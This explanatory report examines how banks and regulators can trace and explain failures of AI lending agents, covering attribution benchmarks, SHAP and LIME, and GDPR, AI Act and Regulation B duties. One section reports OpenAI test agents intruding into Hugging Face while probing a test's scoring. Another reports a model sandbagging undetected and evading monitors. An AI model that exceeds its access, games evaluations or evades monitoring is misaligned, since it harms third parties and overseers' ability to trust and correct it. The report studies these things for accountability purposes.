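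The snapshots had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched the original. An investigator who checked only that the copies agreed with each other would have missed the problem. Checking the final grade for the task would not have revealed it either, because the grade was the same in every case.

That experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how often a bad restoration would lead to the wrong conclusion about a real agent. Still, as a simple precaution, the bank should restore the agent unchanged before testing any explanation and measure how often the result matches the original. If the model runs on someone else's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, and the bank then has to compare many runs of each version.

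The cause may also lie in work that the agent inherited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each attempt started from correct code, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier attempts. In a chain of companies, an investigator who tests only the agent that visibly failed can easily blame it for a supplier's mistake.

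### How well software can find the faulty step

A bank with 1,000 suspect loans can't rerun all of them by hand. Researchers have therefore tried giving the records to a language model and asking it which agent and step caused the failure.

The first widely used test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with some teams assembled automatically and others by hand. People labelled each run with the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. A language model then tried to identify both from the record, reading it all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

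Better models alone have improved this less than one might expect. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the original methods with three current models. When the models read the whole record at once, they chose the right agent in about 62% of runs but the right step in only 15% to 18%. With the halving method, they chose the right step in 32% to 38%. *ReCast* (2026) similarly reports 16% to 32% for recent models that read one step at a time, on Who&When and a newer benchmark.

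More elaborate methods have made most of the progress. *FALAT* (2026), published in June, found the exact step in 46.0% of the automatically assembled runs and 29.1% of the handmade ones. In October, Deng and colleagues reached 52.7% on the two groups combined. Their system maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then lists suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and asks a model to choose among those steps.

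One of their examples resembles the misread bureau code. An agent fetches a table of films, a second agent misses one film while comparing two rankings, and a later step reports five shared titles when there are six. The system correctly traces the wrong final answer back to the comparison.

These are the main results, with the scores of the strongest set-up in each case:

| Test | Type of failure | Right agent | Exact step |
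|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original methods (2025) | Agents' own errors | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | Agents' own errors | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | Agents' own errors | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | Agents' own errors | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full record and reruns | Agents' own errors | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | One planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

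#### Planted errors

The much better result in the last row comes from an easier kind of test. Deng and colleagues used 300 of the text runs in *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each failed run by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting one error, so they know for certain where the failure began.

Planted errors can leave telltale traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation, although finding a real mistake usually requires comparing a step with those before or after it. The program still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the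 time.

Models trained on that benchmark's labels learned to rely on the same accident. They scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. General-purpose models without this training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the labels, so the 80.3% is probably not inflated in this way. However, it measures performance on a single planted error, and a bank's agent will usually fail in other ways.

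Another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, AFTraj, mixes planted and natural failures. The word-counting program located 65.7% of the planted failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, located 48.1% and 54.5%. Both located 50.3% overall. A bank choosing a tool by its overall score should ask the seller for a separate score on natural failures.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reran a benchmark's published method with a small model and got roughly the published accuracy, but the method did not beat a corrected baseline on either part of the data.

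#### Missing inputs

TraceElephant matters most for a chain of companies because it measures how much harder it is to trace a failure when the record is incomplete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and kept what each agent received as well as what it produced. With the full record, their standard method found the exact step responsible for the failure in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the description of the system was also missing.

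Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. A bank is in a similar position if its vendor hands over only the agent's outputs.

Even the 30% accuracy depends on the investigator knowing the right answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 26%. A bank knows the right answer when a code has been misread, but often doesn't when the task was to judge whether someone can afford a loan.

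Human experts find this hard too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Chen and colleagues' annotators initially agreed at 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step. Part of the difficulty is defining the decisive step. Suppose the bank had a gateway meant to reject any loan without a credit file, and it let this one through. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the agent's misreading. Chen and colleagues would choose the gateway's failure, because the loan could still have been stopped until then. In a real dispute, the first answer points to the vendor and the second to the bank.

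Software does better on the coarser question of whether a coding agent failed or its task was defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that makes this judgment. When it could run code and tests in a sandbox, the system agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.83 between system and people, 0.93 between people, on a similar scale). Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task.

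For the bank, the sensible use of these tools is to narrow down where a person should look. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' system came within three steps of the error in 69% to 72% of runs. Simply asking a model to read the whole record did about as well, at 61% to 73%, so the more elaborate method is worth using mainly when the exact step matters. The benchmarks also come from research systems in which one team held every record, so a tool that has to work from five companies' logs would probably do worse.

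### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but finding out whose agents were responsible required another company's records.

- May: the behaviour behind the intrusion emerged in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI then missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
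- 11 to 13 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).
- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous agent system had driven it throughout. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners or customers, and promised to contact any that it had.
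- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident. In an update on 29 July it added that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks and to other third parties.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

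Hugging Face was able to establish from its logs within days that the intruder was software and what it had touched. Identifying the organisation behind it took about a week from the end of the attack and happened partly by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI's investigation led it to ask Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack. The credentials seem to have linked the two companies' logs, which otherwise had no shared reference.

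Finding the cause took longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model, but several models were under test. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. A case like this may have no single decisive step. OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both security and *alignment*, meaning that the models' actions did not match the goals of their tasks.

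The explanation of the agents' goal also changed. At the end of July, when Hugging Face published its technical review, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to help them pass a test. METR, which could study the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR's account deserves more weight because it draws on records that Hugging Face did not have. But those records include the models' written reasoning, which does not reliably show what caused their actions.

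OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune notes. That period covers the attack but not the warning signs in the preceding weeks or the week in which OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. For both, the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and promises a more centralised process for responding to incidents.

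## Explaining an automated decision when parts of it come from outside

Suppose the bank has traced the application that the lending agent refused at 10:10. The trace records when the application arrived, which report the bureau sent, which version of the agent ran and when the refusal went out. The applicant, whose file the bureau had confused with a namesake's, asks why she didn't get the loan. The trace only records what happened, so the bank also needs an *explanation*, which is an account of why the decision came out as it did.

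A record can be complete without showing whether the credit bureau's report or the applicant's income made the difference, and an explanation can be convincing but wrong. If the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low, but the log shows that the agent never read her income, then the bank's explanation is wrong, and the log still doesn't show what decided the outcome.

### General behaviour and single decisions

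The Financial Stability Board distinguishes *global explainability*, which concerns how a system behaves overall, from *local explainability*, which concerns a single output. For a credit-scoring model, a global explanation might show which factors matter most across all borrowers, while a local one might show the factors behind one borrower's score. For an agent, a global explanation would describe its typical sequences of steps, while a local one would follow the reasoning, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to one outcome.

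The refused woman needs a local explanation, while a supervisor looking for discrimination mostly needs a global one. Neither can replace the other. For example, income may be the most important factor across all borrowers and still have counted in this woman's favour. The Board's local explanation of an agent is also close to a trace, so it may show every step the agent took without explaining why.

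### A score the bank can explain

Assume for now that the agent applies a simple points system. Every applicant starts with 600 points and needs 580 to get a loan. The woman gains 20 points for her income, loses 45 for missed payments and loses 10 because she moved house recently:

600 + 20 − 45 − 10 = 565

She is 15 points short. Missed payments account for 45 of the 55 points she lost, so they are the main reason, and short residence is the second. Her income raised her score.

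A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. With half the penalty for missed payments, she would have passed:

600 + 20 − 22.5 − 10 = 587.5

Cutting that penalty by at least 15 points would have been enough. Removing the residence penalty would have left her with 575 points, which was still too few.

The missed payments belong to the woman's namesake. Without the penalty for them, she would have scored 610. The calculation correctly explains the decision even though one of its inputs is false, and because she has never missed a payment, she can see at once what to dispute.

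The list of reasons can change with the comparison the bank makes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts two standard methods, which the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes. A lender can compare each of the applicant's factors with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give these results:

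| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +20 | +15 | +5 | +30 | −10 |
| Missed payments | −45 | −20 | −25 | −8 | −37 |
| Residence | −10 | −12 | +2 | −5 | −5 |
| Total score | 565 | 583 | −18 | 617 | −52 |

When the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed, missed payments are the only reason for the decision. Income becomes the second reason when the comparison is with all applicants. Although income added 20 points to this applicant's score, it added 30 to the average applicant's.

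Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour a comparison close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. They contrast this with a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo. That procedure allows such a comparison, but its published example uses an applicant who is at the 75th percentile, a favourable value, on every factor.

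### When the bureau sends one number

Now suppose that the bureau weighs the same three facts itself and sends the bank only the result, −35. The bank's calculation becomes:

600 − 35 = 565

The decision is the same, but the bank can explain much less of it:

| Question | Bank has the three inputs | Bank has only the bureau's number |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent apply the pass mark correctly? | Yes, 565 is below 580 | Yes, 565 is below 580 |
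| What counted against her? | Missed payments, then short residence | Something in the bureau's file |
| What would have changed the result? | Half the missed-payment penalty | A bureau number of −20 or better |
| What should she check for errors? | Her payment history | The whole file |

An applicant with no missed payments who lost 5 points for income and 30 for residence would also receive −35. The bank would have to give both applicants the same explanation, although one should check her payment history and the other might only need to wait.

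The bank also loses most of its global explanation. It can describe its own pass mark but not how heavily the bureau penalises people who have moved recently. If the bureau changes its formula, the bank may not notice.

If the bureau added a list of the main factors, such as "missed payments" and "length of residence", the woman would know where to look. Without the points, the bank still couldn't work out which change would have got her the loan.

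### Dividing up a complex model's decision

A points system is easy to explain because each factor has a separate effect. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. *Feature attribution* methods estimate how much each input contributed to the result.

One of the most widely used methods, SHAP, builds on the Shapley value from game theory. The version common in credit starts from a reference applicant who passed, switches that person's details to the refused applicant's one at a time, and records how the score changes. Because the order of the switches can affect the size of each change, it averages the changes over all possible orders. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused applicant with several who passed, and switches related details together. For a simple points system, this kind of averaging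 gives exactly the differences in the table of averages above.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

Both methods require running the model on applications that nobody submitted. The bank can do this with its own model, and with a vendor's if the vendor allows it. It probably can't ask the bureau to score thousands of imaginary people, so it can attribute a decision to the bureau score but not to the factors behind that score.

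Shanklin and colleagues show how attribution can hide the most useful fact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The method switches factors one at a time, so whichever of credit history and credit use it switches second gets all 4 points. Averaged over both orders, each gets 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications and omits the combination that raised the score most.

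Correcting only the credit use figure would have lowered the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice. If that figure was wrong, nothing in the notice would have prompted the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it would fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

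In that second case, two standard tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model also give opposite results if a notice names only one of the two bad factors. One test removes the named factor and checks whether the case for refusal weakens. The notice fails this test because the other factor still supports refusal just as strongly. The other test keeps only the named factor and checks whether the case for refusal survives, which it does, so the notice passes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an institution has to justify its choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

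### How far the methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured how much SHAP and LIME disagree when explaining the same model. They trained the model to predict default on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, then used each method to rank its inputs by importance. The two top-ten lists shared eight factors, but the top threes shared only one. The top factor under LIME ranked eleventh under SHAP. The agreement in how the two methods ordered the eight shared factors was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few factors, agreement that weak could be chance.

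The rankings come from one dataset and one model, and they describe the model's general behaviour rather than a single refusal. Still, a bank that reports the top two or three factors could give different reasons depending on the software it bought.

Some of the disagreement is random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME and a common form of SHAP both work from samples, so running either one twice on the same input gives different numbers. In that paper's tests, grouping a numerical input into bands had little effect on LIME's ranking of the factors, and rerunning LIME changed the ranking more. Related inputs cause a deeper problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that when postcode and race are correlated, SHAP can split the credit between them in a way that misleads people about the source of discrimination.

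Pratama and Tseng found a similar effect with a lender's internal loan grade. A simpler model relied heavily on whether the applicant had defaulted before. In the complex model, that factor ranked 16th out of 17 because the loan grade contained most of the same information. An explanation that cited the grade would have described the model accurately but been of little use to an applicant whose real problem was an old default. A bureau score can obscure the factors behind it in the same way.

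The Financial Stability Board suggests combining two or more methods. Averaging them is risky because the average of two conflicting rankings may be a ranking that neither method supports. Pratama and Tseng prefer to look at which factors appear in both lists. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends presenting disagreement as uncertainty. In its credit data, two methods showed clear effects of age in several age groups, while a third showed almost none outside the youngest group.

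Banks may also want a language model to turn the attribution scores into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model, Phi-2, and audited one case in detail, in which an applicant earning $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount. The generated text cited the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons against the applicant, although the attribution scored all three as reducing the risk. It omitted the size of the loan, which was the largest factor.

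One failure by an old, small model is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. In any case, such mistakes are easy to guard against. A program can check that the letter names only factors from the list, gets their direction right and includes the largest one. If the letter fails, the bank can send a standard template instead.

### Three kinds of evidence about an agent

Suppose the bank drops the points system and lets the lending agent judge the whole file. There is no formula to take apart, so the bank has to explain the refusal from other evidence:

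| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action records | What the agent read and did, and in what order | One step can follow another without being caused by it | Bank, vendor |
| Repeated runs with one input changed | Whether that input affects the result, and how often | Needs the same software and model as on the day | Bank, with the vendor's and model host's help |
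| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote about its decision | May omit what drove the answer | Model host, vendor |

Action records are best at ruling reasons out, such as an income figure that the agent never read.

Repeated runs are the best evidence of a cause, as in the comparison of the agent's two software versions. Suppose the bank runs her application 20 times unchanged and gets 19 refusals. It then removes only the namesake's missed payments and gets 2 refusals in 20 runs. If it instead changes only her length of residence, making it longer, it gets 18. The missed payments clearly matter, but the drop from 19 to 18 could easily be chance.

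As described earlier, changing one input at a time misses factors that matter only in combination. With ten inputs and 20 runs per test, single changes take 200 runs, and testing every pair takes another 900. A bank can't do that for every complaint, but it can test the factor the customer disputes. It can also run the full set of tests on a sample of cases to learn how the agent generally behaves.

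### Tests of stated reasoning

Stated reasoning is the easiest of the three to obtain because the model has already written it. Most recent models write a *chain of thought*, a sequence of working steps, before they answer. Researchers have tested whether these steps reveal what drove the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If the lending agent behaves similarly, a detail in the file could decide an application without appearing in its written reasoning.

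Those questions were often easy enough to answer without written steps. METR found later in 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when a model needed it to solve the problem. Judging a loan application could be either kind of task, so the bank should test this on its own cases.

OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a reassuring sign from a test called CoT-Control, which found that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their chain of thought.

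That sign weakened with Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Forkast reports that a score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 60.9% for Astra. An investigator has less reason to trust a model's reasoning if the model can shape it on request, although Forkast describes the higher score as an improvement.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less *monitorable*, meaning that its chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

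OpenAI says its findings about evasion are largely based on tests where it told the model to evade. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a drop in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These tests measure whether the chain of thought would reveal misconduct, whereas a bank wants to know whether the reason given for refusing a loan was the real one. The results therefore don't show how often Astra would misreport its reason for a refusal. But they are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a transcript of the decision, and they come from the company with the most access to the model.

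The bank also has no control over this. If the agent vendor moves to a new model, the written reasoning may suddenly become less informative, even if every loan decision stays the same. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites experts who fear that other companies will take the reported design further, until people cannot read the models' reasoning at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry-wide standard for keeping that reasoning readable.

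Stated reasoning is safer to use as a source of ideas to test. If the agent wrote that it refused the woman for missed payments, the bank can remove those payments from her record and run the case again. If the agent still refuses her, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

When an institution can't explain a system well enough, the Financial Stability Board suggests other controls, such as narrower uses, comparison with a second model and closer human review. If those aren't enough, it suggests a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. For small loans, the bank could let the agent collect the documents and leave the decision to the points system. The Board accepts less explainability in some fraud detection, where accuracy may matter more.

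### Three legal duties to explain

Three laws are particularly relevant to the lending example, if the bank also lends in the EU and the United States:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision | The organisation that uses the AI system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Significant decisions based on most Annex III systems, even if a person took part | Credit refusals and some other unfavourable credit decisions, automated or not |
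| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| When | On request | On request | Within 30 days, or on request if the lender first gives notice of the right |

Article 86 does not cover medical software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since the article applies to Annex III and not Annex I. A patient seeking an explanation would have to rely on the GDPR or national health law.

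#### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading judgment on the GDPR duty to explain automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

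Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, the opposite of the result that had lost her the contract. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that, to check the company's account, she needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

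The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have altered the result. The calculation that ends in 587.5 is this kind of explanation, provided the bank translates the points into facts about her payments. Telling her only "−35 from the bureau" would probably not be enough.

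Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

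Dun & Bradstreet knew its own formula, so the Court did not have to decide what a bank should do when a supplier withholds one. Since complexity does not excuse a failure to explain a decision, a supplier's reluctance seems unlikely to excuse it either.

The customer can sometimes go directly to the bureau. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, a bureau's score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the lending example, the bureau could then have to explain the −35 to the woman, and the bank could have to explain the pass mark and anything else its agent considered. She has a separate right to a copy of her data, and would probably discover the namesake's missed payments that way.

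#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 of the AI Act mainly adds a right to an explanation of decisions in which a person took part. If a bank employee reads the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision, the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 would still apply. It depends on the Act's high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

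The duty falls on the bank, not on the agent's vendor or the bureau. The article doesn't specify how much about an outside score the "main elements" include. The bank could argue that the bureau's score was the main element, but an explanation that gave only the score would hardly be meaningful to the woman.

#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required US lenders to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

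The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, according to the CFPB's official interpretation. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the notice can be very short. The lender can list "length of residence" without explaining that the residence was too short, and the CFPB considers it unlikely that more than four reasons would help. US law does not require the lender to say what would have changed the decision.

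Outside information does not relieve the lender of this duty. *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, quotes the part of the regulation that says telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Disclosing that the lender used a credit report is not enough either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to pass on the main factors that lowered a bureau's score, but under the CFPB's interpretation, this list does not replace the lender's own reasons.

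Under rules that RegAlert reproduces, the lender must also tell the customer that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. If the lender has only the bureau's score, the woman may find that neither company can properly explain why she was refused.

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, and it issued a second in 2023. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The statute and the official interpretation remain in force, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons when they use AI.

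In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that mainly narrows the protection against discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the duty to give reasons in place. The rule took effect on 21 July and is being challenged in federal court, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the consumer law organisation NCLC.

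An agent that judges the whole file doesn't fit neatly into this framework. Regulation B classes every lending system other than statistically sound credit scoring as "judgmental", which would probably include the agent. For judgmental systems, the official interpretation requires reasons that relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but in the lending example no person made the decision. The bank can show from its log which parts of the file the agent read. It would need the repeated runs to find out which of them counted against the applicant.

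## Challenging a decision and obtaining a review

The woman whom the lending agent refused at 10:10 has now learned that the reason was missed payments, but she knows she has never missed one. To get the loan, she needs someone at the bank to reopen the decision. She also needs the credit bureau to remove her namesake's debts from her file, or the next lender will probably refuse her too.

### From the refusal to a corrected file

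Under European data protection law, a complete challenge could go like this:

1. The bank tells her that software refused the application and explains, in the same message, how to object.
2. It gives its reasons and names the bureau as the source of the missed payments.
3. She gets a copy of her file from the bureau. It lists two debts at an address where she has never lived, under another date of birth. She sends the bank the file and proof of her identity.
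4. The bank suspends the effect of the refusal as far as it can. It keeps the application open at the original interest rate and stops using the disputed entries. Under the GDPR, she can require a company to restrict its use of disputed data while it checks them.
5. An employee with the power to change the result compares the debts with her documents. Without the 45-point penalty she scores 610, so the employee approves the loan.
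6. The bureau deletes the two debts from her file.
7. The bureau informs the organisations that received the wrong data. The GDPR requires this unless it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A US bureau has to do it only if she asks, and for lenders the duty goes back just six months.

Suspending a decision pending review does little for someone waiting for a loan, since she still has no money. It matters far more when an agent freezes an account, because the customer's rent may fall due before anyone reviews the freeze.

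The bank and the bureau normally have a month each to answer her, so a reviewer who waits for the bureau can double the delay. Rerunning the agent on the same file would not help, because it would produce the same score of 565 points. If her documents plainly show that the debts belong to someone else, the reviewer can approve the loan at once and report the error to the bureau.

Correcting a credit file does not reopen earlier refusals. If three other lenders turned the applicant down that month, the credit bureau has to tell them about the correction, but the GDPR does not expressly require them to reconsider, so she may have to approach each one herself. The bank should keep the false entries in its log, marked as wrong, because they are evidence of why the agent refused her.

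### When the bureau's score is the decision

The steps above assume that the bank made the decision. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment mentioned earlier, the CJEU held that the credit bureau makes the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the bureau's score.

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

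Article 22 of the GDPR applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. SCHUFA's software clearly produced the score automatically, and the dispute was over whether a score is a decision or only preparation for one.

The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the score. It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap. The bureau would not owe OQ the special explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender would owe it but would generally lack the information to give it.

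Article 22 therefore applies to the bureau itself. It prohibits automated decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The law firm Michalsons explains that OQ's case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law validly authorises the scoring.

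How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took the answer from the German court's description. Another bureau could produce evidence that lenders treat its scores as one factor among many. The same score could even count as an automated decision when one lender uses it but only as background information when another does, and the bureau may not know how each lender uses it.

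If the bank in the lending example adds the bureau's score to 600 and checks the total, the score determines the decision. The score's role is less obvious when an agent assesses the whole file. The bank could test it by rerunning a sample of applications with only the score changed. If the decision nearly always follows the score, both companies should assume that the judgment applies.

### The British rules since February 2026

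The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, with restrictions mainly on sensitive data |
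| "Solely automated" | Not defined in the article | No meaningful human involvement |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, a right to contest | The same three, plus information about the decision |
| Score from another company | Can itself be the decision | No express rule |

The woman who was refused a loan can demand a review under either law. The main difference is that a UK bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to use its lending agent. Because the SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, British courts may also take it into account but don't have to follow it.

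A UK firm may not base a significant automated decision even partly on sensitive data, such as trade union membership or health, without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. An ordinary loan decision falls under this restriction if the lending agent takes account of union fees shown on a payslip, which the bank may not expect. The safest solution is to remove such details before the agent sees the payslip.

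The Act lists the four safeguards but gives little detail on how to provide them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers this in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires firms to give information about the particular decision rather than a general privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data was used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found. The firm should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the result, which would lead the woman directly to the bureau.

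According to the draft, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, and should have access to the original facts the system used and any new evidence from the customer. The firm should record how the reviewer examined the case. It has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. Random spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the customer has to be able to start the review.

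The safeguards may not apply at all if a person took part before the decision was made. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), this involvement counts only if the person could actually influence the outcome and considered the relevant facts. In a recruitment example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager weighs the successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Only the decision about the successful candidate had meaningful human involvement.

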